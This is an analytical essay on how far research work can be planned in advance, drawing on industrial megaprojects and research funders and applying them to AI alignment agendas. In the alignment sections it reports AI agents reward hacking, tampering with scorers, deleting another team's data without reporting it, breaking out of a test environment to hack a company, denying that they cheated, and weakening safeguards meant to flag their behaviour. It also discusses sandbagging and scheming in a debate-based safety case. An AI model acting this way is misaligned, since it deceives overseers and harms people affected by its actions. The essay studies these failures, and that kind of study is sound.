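Robert Cooper and Elko Kleinschmidt found strong support for early definition in a 1987 study that compared 123 successful new industrial products with 80 failures. A product was sharply defined if the team had agreed on the target market, the customers' needs, the product concept and the specifications before development. About 85 percent of sharply defined products succeeded, compared with about 26 percent of poorly defined ones.

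A gap of almost 60 percentage points is probably too large to reflect definition alone. Managers described the projects after they knew which had succeeded, so they may have remembered failed products as more vaguely defined than they were. Minor improvements on existing products are also easier to define and less risky to sell.

The difference in markets may explain much of the conflict with the software results. MacCormack and colleagues accept that a staged process with a fixed early design works in stable environments, and cite later work by Cooper and Kleinschmidt as evidence. A maker of industrial pumps can ask customers what they need and get an answer that will still be true in two years. In 1996, people who had barely used the web had to try a browser before they could say what they wanted from one.

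The two studies also agree more than they seem to. Cooper and Kleinschmidt's definition consists largely of knowing what customers need, and the software teams that released early versions were trying to learn the same thing. The studies differ on whether a team could learn it before starting to build. Cooper and Kleinschmidt's study also measured commercial success, while the software study measured reviewers' opinions of quality.

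### Funding scientists instead of projects

Research funding is a closer comparison for work whose method is unknown. Most US biomedical researchers depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for which they propose a specific project with stated aims. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, instead appoints scientists for several years at a time and lets them change direction. HHMI reviews their work later than NIH does and is more tolerant of early failure.

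*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared how output changed over time for 73 HHMI investigators and for 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked mainly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators.

After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also began working on newer topics. This fits the idea that researchers explore more when they don't have to promise particular results.

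The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier bets. But they published 39 percent more papers overall, so about 39 percent more of these flops would be expected without any extra risk. The increase in top papers is more informative, because it means that each paper was about 40 percent more likely to reach the top 1 percent (1.96/1.39 = 1.41).

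Freedom from a set project was only one of several differences between the groups. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, more time between reviews, and considerable prestige, which helps attract talented students. It selected people it expected to do exceptionally well, and its judges may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The comparison is good evidence that this combination worked for very able scientists. It can't show how much of the benefit would have remained if HHMI had kept the money and long appointments but required a project plan, or how the same freedom would affect an average researcher.

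Citations also measure influence rather than success at a chosen task. A scientist who sets out to cure one disease and makes a famous discovery about another counts as a success for HHMI, but might not for a funder who needed a cure for the first.

### Revising milestones at ARPA-E

A funder that wants a particular result can set milestones at the start and change them as the work proceeds. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency, supports risky energy technology. The technology in its early programs was mostly at TRL 2 to 4, a stage that GAO wants to keep out of weapon programs. The average project receives $2.3 million. Researchers and a program director agree on a budget, a timeline and technical milestones, then meet at least quarterly to review them.

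The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes in a quarter or more of the periods measured. Milestone changes were probably more common than this, because the agency's database didn't record changes to a milestone's target or date. The average project also received an extra half year and $0.2 million. Far fewer projects were ended early (25 of the 440 completed, or 6 percent).

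Each quarter, program directors rated projects green if they were on track, yellow if they had missed milestones but could recover, and red if they had missed major milestones and might not recover. A red project had a 34 percent chance of improving by the next quarter. A rule that ended every project after its first red rating would have stopped some that later recovered.

But the ratings are a poor measure of whether flexibility works. If a program director lowers a target that a team has missed, the team's next rating may improve even though the technology hasn't. Judging a construction project against a revised budget has the same problem. ARPA-E's records don't include the reason for each milestone change, so the National Academies couldn't tell whether directors were learning from results or excusing poor ones.

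*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines these decisions using the agency's internal data. Program staff changed timelines more often than budgets, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose timeline or budget had been cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications, than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The paper concludes that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive.

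That conclusion is plausible, because the staff seem to have moved time and money away from weak projects. But losing time and money could also cause a project to produce less. A proper test would need similar projects whose plans nobody was allowed to change, and the National Academies found no such control group. Their review relied on Goldstein and Kearney for much of its analysis, so the two sources are not independent. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, who include Goldstein and Kearney, limit their case for the model to research with a practical mission and a technology at an early stage.

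ARPA-E still uses early definition. Every project starts with written targets, which are the basis for discussion at quarterly meetings. When a team misses a target, the program director tries to find out what the team has learned, then decides whether to change the target, the date or the project. A plan can be useful in this way even if almost nobody expects it to stay the same.

### The Manhattan Project

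The American program to build an atomic bomb succeeded without a settled design. It pursued two routes to plutonium and three to enriched uranium at the same time because nobody could tell which would work (Acquisition Talk, *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, 2020). Lenfle and Loch use the program in *Lost Roots* (2010) to argue that project management once included methods for very uncertain work and later abandoned them in favor of control.

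None of the three uranium methods was good enough alone. In early 1945 managers began feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into another, and the combination produced enough for a bomb. The plutonium work needed an even larger change. Scientists at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium made in a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start too early and ruin the explosion. They switched to crushing a ball of plutonium with explosives, an idea a small group had been studying since 1943, and tested it successfully in July 1945.

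Some careful engineering also proved valuable for reasons nobody had foreseen. When the chemical company DuPont built the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, its engineers added about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Soon after the reactor started, it shut itself down because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing neutrons. The operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the spare channels. No study had revealed the problem in time, but the spare channels made it much cheaper to correct.

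A single success can't show that this approach usually works, and historians have little reason to study expensive programs that tried several methods and failed with all of them. The atomic bomb project also had unusual advantages. The government spent about $2 billion on it and gave it wartime priority for people and materials, so managers could fund several routes at once. The goal was clear, and everyone could agree on a test of whether the bomb worked.

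Other famous projects of the period were less open-ended. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile program. Both have a reputation for radical innovation, but Polaris relied on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project explored different options at the same time.

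Lenfle and Loch argue that the discipline has since confined itself to "moderately novel projects with a clear mission". If they are right, most of the evidence for front-end definition comes from projects that are well suited to early definition. RAND's sample was a partial exception, but even there no estimate reached full definition until R&D was complete.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, combined a building that engineers could define with a scientific goal that nobody knew how to reach. Its 192 laser beams heat a small metal can, and the X-rays from the can crush a capsule of hydrogen until the atoms fuse. The goal was ignition, meaning the fusion would release more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

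Engineers could specify the National Ignition Facility's lasers, mirrors and building in detail before construction, but the project still went over budget. Construction began in 1997 and finished in 2009, several years late, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. By 2012 the laser had reached its intended energy of 1.8 megajoules.

The campaign to achieve ignition failed to meet its deadline of the end of September 2012. Simulations had suggested the planned targets would ignite, but the real capsules compressed less evenly than predicted, and capsule material mixed with the fuel. Researchers spent the next ten years changing the capsules, the metal can around them and the timing of the laser pulse. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15.

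The weak point was the simulations, which belong to process knowledge, not scope definition. The researchers needed the finished laser to learn how a capsule would behave at pressures no one had yet produced in a laboratory. More complete drawings of the building could not have shown this. The researchers could recover when their first targets failed because the targets were separate from the laser, so a new capsule design didn't require a new building.

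## Which parts of AI alignment research can be defined in advance?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It includes training methods, tests for unintended behavior, and theories about when people could trust a system whose work they can't check.

Researchers can define much of alignment research in advance, particularly tests for behavior that people recognize when they see it. They mostly can't yet define a method for keeping a system honest once it outperforms the people judging it, and nobody knows how well results from today's models will carry over to stronger ones.

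Three questions, matching the three kinds of early knowledge about a plant, help sort the work. Has someone specified the deliverable? Has the method worked at any scale? Does anyone know the relations that govern the result? The answers below are rough judgments about five pieces of work.

| Work | Deliverable specified? | Method has worked? | Governing relations known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tests of cheating agents (2026) | Yes, as a percentage | Yes, on 20 models | No |
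| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2021) | Mostly, in words | Only in easier versions | No |
| OpenAI's Superalignment program (2023) | Partly | Only in early experiments | No |
| The UK AI Security Institute's debate argument (2025) | Yes, as four claims to establish | In small experiments, with mixed results | Partly, for idealized debaters |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability work since 2025 | Yes, one task at a time | Yes, for some monitoring | Rarely |

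### Counting how often agents cheat

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or moving files. Agents sometimes find a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks.

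Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

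OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A developer could easily write such a number into a project plan, for example by requiring a rate below 1 percent before release. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a developer to improve the score by training on them.

The average cheating rate doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. An average of 8 percent could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the rest. Tests of this size also can't rule out rare cheating. An agent that cheats 0.3 percent of the time, or about 3,000 times in a million tasks, would still have a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without cheating (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05).

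The larger gap is in knowing what makes an agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem without access to teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

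A low score for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a team of hundreds. The solvent company is in a similar position, with a pilot reactor that works but no way to calculate what a larger one will do. But Vaid's experiments changed one condition at a time, such as the label on the cheat, so they also begin to provide the knowledge needed to predict how larger teams will behave.

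Whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behavior elsewhere is a separate question. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that it does, and some evidence supports this. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also describes a July incident in which the cheating was itself the serious harm, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

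Results also depend on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who relied on the models' own accounts would have missed much of the cheating.

### A problem stated without a method

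In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, sets out a problem and asks for a solution. The main example is an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and fix a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would see the picture on the screen and think the diamond was safe, while the AI's internal calculations might reflect that it was gone. ARC wants a way to train the AI to report what it knows.

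The difficulty is that people can only correct the AI's answers in training when they know the truth themselves. Two different systems would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the AI knows, and the other reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and then nobody can supply the right answer.

The deliverable is a training method that reliably produces the first system. One researcher proposes a method, and another looks for a plausible situation in which it would produce the wrong system. ARC treats a single such situation as enough to require more work on the method. The specification is less precise about what it means for a model to "know" something, which ARC conveys largely through examples.

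In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposals and received 197. It gave prizes to 32 and paid out $274,000 in total, including smaller awards. It also published counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas. Stating the problem clearly was useful because outsiders could contribute and reviewers could reject an idea without building anything, but none of this work supplied a method for solving the problem.

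Researchers have made more progress on easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt, then fitted simple detectors to the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. The researchers could measure this because they knew the correct answers, which people in the vault example do not know.

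ARC has since moved to the more basic question of how to explain a neural network's behavior in a mathematically precise way. By late 2025 it was trying to estimate a network's average output from its internal structure, more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power. That goal has a clear test and applies to small networks that exist now. ARC kept its original aim, but defining the next piece of work took several years of research.

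### A four-year deadline

OpenAI announced its Superalignment program in July 2023. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and set aside 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to do the rest. This intermediate product was fairly well specified. The final one was much less so, since OpenAI would count the problem as solved only once it had convinced the wider research community with evidence and arguments.

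The team had one notable early result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023). The experiment used a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way performed close to GPT-3.5's level, well above its supervisor's. The method worked much worse on the kind of human preference data used to train ChatGPT. The paper also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated the weak model's.

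Superalignment thus had a date and a budget before it had a working method. IPA found that industrial projects driven by deadlines tend to go badly, but this program didn't last long enough to show whether the same was true of it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after about ten months, when both leaders left. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20 percent. Better technical definition would probably not have fixed either problem, though a schedule for allocating computing power would have exposed the shortfall sooner.

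OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher, and in October 2025 it set a target of March 2028, eight months after the original deadline for solving the whole alignment problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports strong progress toward that target and proposes using such a researcher for alignment too. The company adds that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without human help and stays aligned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

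### Working backward from a safety argument

The UK AI Security Institute starts from the safety case a developer would eventually need to make. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and engineers in fields such as defense write them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a system that doesn't exist yet and used the gaps in the argument to decide what research to do.

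The imagined system is a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. During training, two copies of the AI debate the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which copy is right. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because a copy's opponent can expose its lies.

Four claims have to hold for the argument to work.

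| Claim | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | Proof that neither is holding back strategies that would earn a high reward |
| When both play that well, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases | Debate rules that defeat false arguments too tangled to refute, and sufficiently reliable human judges |
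| The error rate stays below a limit during use | Continued training while the system works |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A secure setting in which no few mistakes can do great damage |

The fourth claim has a fairly exact meaning. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause and k the delay before the developer retrains the system. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the system makes 500 decisions between updates, bad decisions can cost at most $500,000 before the developer can correct the system. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over T steps, compared with an aligned system, would grow no faster than ρk√T. The bound on the average shortfall per step would therefore shrink over time, falling to a tenth if the system ran 100 times as long.

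The proposed setting is specified in as much detail as a plant layout. One copy of the system answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. Questions that depend on value judgments are out of scope.

The method is much less mature than the setting. Experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but they haven't found the same gain when the judges know about as much as the debaters. The theory is strongest for debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have. Optimal play between such debaters would let a judge settle questions far too hard to work out alone. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong argument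 of this kind with current techniques. The new debate rules they were counting on appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). Those rules depend on the assumption that small changes in the input probabilities don't change the answer much.

Many researchers worry about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, but Buhl and colleagues call the idea "hard to conceptualise and formalise". They instead ask whether a model is passing up reward it could have earned, which is the narrower question in the first row of the table. This substitution may be the most useful step in the sketch. Nobody knew how to answer the narrower question either, but researchers could list half a dozen approaches and say what success would look like.

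*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticizes this line of work for adopting the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In established industries, it argues, a safety case is a tool for finding and reducing hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write arguments for use after development ends. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which would change how a developer trains the system. But the sketch covers one danger in one setting, and an engineer assessing a chemical plant would start with a much longer list of possible hazards.

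### Interpretability after 2025

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognizable concept, and that people could eventually use the features to follow a model's reasoning.

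In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that a linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than detectors built from the autoencoder's features. A linear probe is little more than a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The test included kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. After this disappointing result, the team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

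*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific problems that bear on safety. The team now measures progress on a concrete task that stands in for the real goal. It still allows open-ended exploration, but with a time limit.

This made the deliverable much clearer, because a team can tell when it has detected harmful prompts better than the simplest method, but not when it has finished "understanding the network". The definition came after several years of work, partly because that work had failed. If the team had fixed a detailed plan for autoencoders in 2023 and measured itself on completing it, it might still have scored well.

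By January 2026, the simpler approach was in use in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did poorly on very long ones, so the team designed new kinds of probe to handle them. It also reports that the results informed the probes Google uses to catch misuse of its Gemini models. The team worked around a scaling problem by testing at the larger scale, without a theory that would have predicted the problem.

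*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's reply to the pragmatic view, argues that fully understanding networks remains a worthwhile goal and that reports of its failure were exaggerated. The two camps disagree mainly about whether process knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake. A probe that works today gives little warning of when it will stop working, and an explanation might give more. But several years of effort hadn't produced explanations good enough to beat a linear probe on the task Google DeepMind chose.

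### Readiness scales for machine learning

Lavin and Renard proposed a version of technology readiness levels (TRLs) for machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expanded it in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). They argue that teams typically rush development, test models on a few tidy datasets, and discover problems after release.

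| Level | What the team does | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the literature and works out the mathematics | Approval from the head of the lab |
| 1 | Runs small experiments on sample data, with rough code | Review by fellow researchers |
| 2 | Tests the idea in a simulated setting and writes formal requirements | Documented, reproducible support for its earlier claims |
| 3 | Rewrites the code as a sound prototype | Review by engineers as well as researchers |
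| 4 | Demonstrates the method on real data | Evidence that it is useful in at least one application |
| 5 | Hands it from research to product development | Completed tests from earlier levels and agreed product requirements |

Higher levels cover product engineering and use. A system has the same level as its least mature part, which avoids the problem with averaging a spacecraft's TRLs.

The scale requires less definition in early research than a checklist for a chemical plant would. A team doesn't write formal requirements until level 2, after its first experiments, and Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing of code at level 1. They also expect some work to return from level 2 to basic research as a normal part of the process. An alignment team could adopt these rules without knowing its method in advance.

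The scale doesn't account for the difference between the systems a team can test and the ones it worries about. Level 4 requires real, representative data, which doesn't exist for a method meant to control a system smarter than any built so far. In training from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. This method would sit near the top of the scale for chatbots, where developers have used it for years, but near the bottom for supervising work that the raters can't judge, so giving it a single rating would be misleading.

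Readiness tests are also reliable only if the thing being tested behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, as a pump does. Buhl and colleagues have to allow for a model that deliberately avoids certain strategies in training so that developers won't reinforce them. Such a model could pass every review up to the last.

Engineers have responded to gaps like these by inventing more scales. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts TRLs to autonomous spacecraft and lists separate scales for algorithms, data, manufacturing, commercialization and human use. None of the machine learning levels above requires anyone to know why a method works. Level 6 comes closest, because it requires the team to check how well the model performs when the data in use differ from its training data. This tests one consequence of understanding, but a team could pass it by trial and error.

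### Missing concepts or ordinary engineering

Some researchers think most of alignment can't be defined yet because the concepts are missing. The first step in *The Plan* (2021), by the independent researcher John Wentworth, is to sort out basic confusions about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare the field to alchemy. They argue that developers train models without knowing what forms inside them, and that nobody could try again after a failure with a superhuman system. On this view, adding detail to a plan now wouldn't resolve the planners' confusion.

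Others regard much of alignment as empirical engineering. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that judging a solution is usually easier than producing one, that researchers can measure progress and improve step by step, and that people need only align a system good enough to help with the rest. Anthropic took a similar position in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected safety methods to be extremely hard to plan in advance and to need repeated trials, and it described its research plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change.

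Neither side thinks anyone could write the full plan today. They disagree about whether lessons from current models will apply to stronger ones. If stronger models fail in roughly the ways weaker ones do, only more often or more cleverly, trial and error is sensible because each round of testing informs the next. But if the worst failures appear only once a model can fool its testers, many rounds of improvement might leave researchers no better prepared for them.

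The programs above provide some evidence for both sides. Gray Swan's figures show that developers can build agents that rarely cheat in ways a tester can recognize, as the engineering view would predict. ARC's vault and the institute's missing proof about hidden strategies concern behavior that testers might not recognize, and researchers were still arguing over how to state that problem. People who work on recognizable cheating could easily think the field is mature, while those who study hidden behavior think it has hardly begun.

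### When the researchers are AI agents

AI agents now do a growing share of research, and their performance depends heavily on the task. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". People still choose the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

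In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
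| Watching training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. For its September figures, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably left out much of the open-ended work. The gap between 79 and 25 percent also isn't evidence that clearer definition makes agents succeed, because they mostly failed at code that serves users, which has fairly clear tests for speed and correctness.

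There is a simpler reason to think that definition has become more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends d hours specifying a task and c hours checking the result, and does the work personally, in T hours, if the agent fails. Delegating saves time when

success rate × T > d + c

If a three-hour task takes half an hour to specify and half an hour to check, an agent has to succeed more than a third of the time to save the researcher time, so delegating to an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time is worthwhile. If checking takes two hours, the agent has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time, and the researcher would do better to work alone. Several agents can now attempt a task at once from the same specification, so researchers can get more out of the half hour they spend writing a good one, but a bad one can just as easily misdirect every agent that uses it.

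The formula assumes that the researcher catches every failure. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and get 46 right. If the researcher catches 90 percent of the 54 failures, she accepts about five bad results, and roughly one accepted result in ten is wrong. If she catches only half, she accepts 27 bad results, and more than a third of the accepted results are wrong. For alignment questions that people can't easily judge, more agents could therefore produce more unreliable findings.

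OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, 2026. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about low-quality output. Such problems are likely to be worse in alignment research, because a sign error is easy to confirm once someone points it out, while a flaw in an argument that a model is honest is not.

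Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If agents speed up that kind of work most, capabilities research could advance faster than the less definable parts of alignment, even at a company that wanted to advance both equally.

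Agents may also give wrong results for reasons other than incompetence. EconoTimes cites an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. This is very close to the situation the debate argument addresses, in which an AI that does research undermines the work of the company using it.

AI agents can probably help most with alignment problems that researchers can turn into formal mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line however many agents wrote it. Parts of ARC's work and the theory of debate have this form. A proof checker could confirm that the honest strategy wins under a debate's stated rules, but someone would still have to find out whether a real model trained on human judgments satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

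## How much should a well-defined plan raise confidence in a research agenda?

A well-defined plan should usually raise confidence in a research agenda, but probably by much less than it would for an oil platform. IPA's figures for oil and gas megaprojects allow a rough calculation of the increase for those projects. Nobody has measured how much of that increase carries over to research, so the calculation can only show what different guesses imply.

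### A likelihood ratio from oil and gas

The strength of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up among successes than among failures. If 60 percent of successful projects had a good plan and 20 percent of failed ones did, a good plan has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by this ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back to a probability.

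In IPA's sample, 22 percent of oil and gas megaprojects succeeded, compared with about 65 percent of those that had good definition and the same director throughout.

odds for all projects = 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.28

odds with good definition and a stable director = 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86

likelihood ratio = 1.86 / 0.28 = 6.6

This ratio reflects both good definition and keeping the same director, but someone reading a plan can't know whether the director will stay. Fewer than a third of the well-defined projects that changed director succeeded, which gives a ratio of at most 1.8. If half of all well-defined projects kept their director, about 49 percent would succeed, and the ratio for definition alone would be about 3.4.

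Merrow's *Walking To Run in Megaproject Execution* (2016), an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, gives a more favorable figure. More than 60 percent of megaprojects with the best practical definition succeeded, which implies a ratio above 5, but the article doesn't separate them by whether the director stayed. Complex projects that changed leaders also did worse financially, losing a median of 105 percent of their promised net present value, against about 50 percent for the others. The ratio of 6.6 is therefore a generous estimate of what definition alone is worth.

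### From an oil platform to a research agenda

Suppose an informed reader gives a research agenda a 5 percent chance of success, or odds of 0.053, before looking at how well its plan is defined. If the evidence from oil and gas applies only partly to research, one simple way to adjust for that is to take a root of the likelihood ratio. Taking the square root treats the plan as half as much evidence as it would be in oil and gas, because two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 2.6 would together have a ratio of about 6.6.

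| Degree of transfer | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after seeing a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.6 | 26% |
| Half (square root) | 2.6 | 12% |
| A quarter (fourth root) | 1.6 | 8% |
| None | 1 | 5% |

The 5 percent is invented for illustration, and the degree of transfer is a judgment. Even with full transfer, the agenda would be about three times as likely to fail as to succeed. A reader who already considered the plan when choosing 5 percent shouldn't count it again.

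### Keeping promises and finding a method that works

The main reason to expect the evidence from industrial projects to transfer poorly to research agendas is that success means something different for each. Merrow measures a megaproject's success by "how well we meet promises" on cost, schedule, production and similar matters. An oil platform that fails by this standard usually still produces oil. With a research agenda, the main doubt is often whether the method works at all. A research team could stay on budget, deliver every report on time, and still find that its method is useless.

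It helps to split the agenda's chance of success into two parts:

chance of success = chance that the method can work × chance that the team makes it work, if it can

Suppose these are 10 percent and 50 percent, which gives the original 5 percent. If good definition improves only the team's execution, and multiplies the odds of success there by the full 6.6, the 50 percent becomes 87 percent. The agenda's overall chance then rises to 8.7 percent, and even perfect execution would raise it only to 10 percent.

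Now suppose the figures are reversed, so that the method has a 50 percent chance of being workable and the team has a 10 percent chance of carrying it out. The same improvement in execution raises the overall chance from 5 to 21 percent, so definition deserves more weight when the doubt is mostly about execution.

RAND's results also suggest that the link between good project definition and success applies only weakly to research agendas. In its sample, a good definition score partly reflected the fact that engineers had already answered the main technical questions, whereas researchers can write a detailed plan before answering any of theirs.

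Transfer should be higher for a particular agenda if its method has already worked in a smaller or easier version, or if the team's earlier written predictions about its experiments came true. Detail about the hardest step counts for more than detail about staffing and reports. Transfer should be close to zero if the plan gives only one line to the step nobody knows how to do, or if researchers still disagree about what success would mean. For alignment, it should also be lower if every planned test uses systems much weaker than the ones the method is for.

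The best evidence would come from research itself. Reviewers could score the plans of agendas from ten or twenty years ago without knowing how they turned out, and someone could then compare the scores with the results. That would give a likelihood ratio for research, so we wouldn't have to rely on one from oil and gas projects.

### What happens when funders reward good plans

A good plan is evidence that a research agenda is workable partly because people who understand a problem can more easily plan how to solve it. Once funders select for well-defined plans, all applicants have a reason to write plans that score well. Suppose 60 percent of workable agendas and 20 percent of unworkable ones originally had good plans, so that good plans were 3 times as common among workable agendas. If applicants learn what reviewers want and the shares rise to 90 and 80 percent, that ratio falls to 1.1.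 For an agenda with a 5 percent chance of being workable, a good plan would originally have raised that chance to about 14 percent, but would now raise it to only about 6 percent.

Large projects have long had this problem, since promoters who understate costs are more likely to win approval. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) point out in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* that the line between deliberate distortion and sincere wishful thinking may be thin, so planners can produce a misleading plan without intending to deceive.

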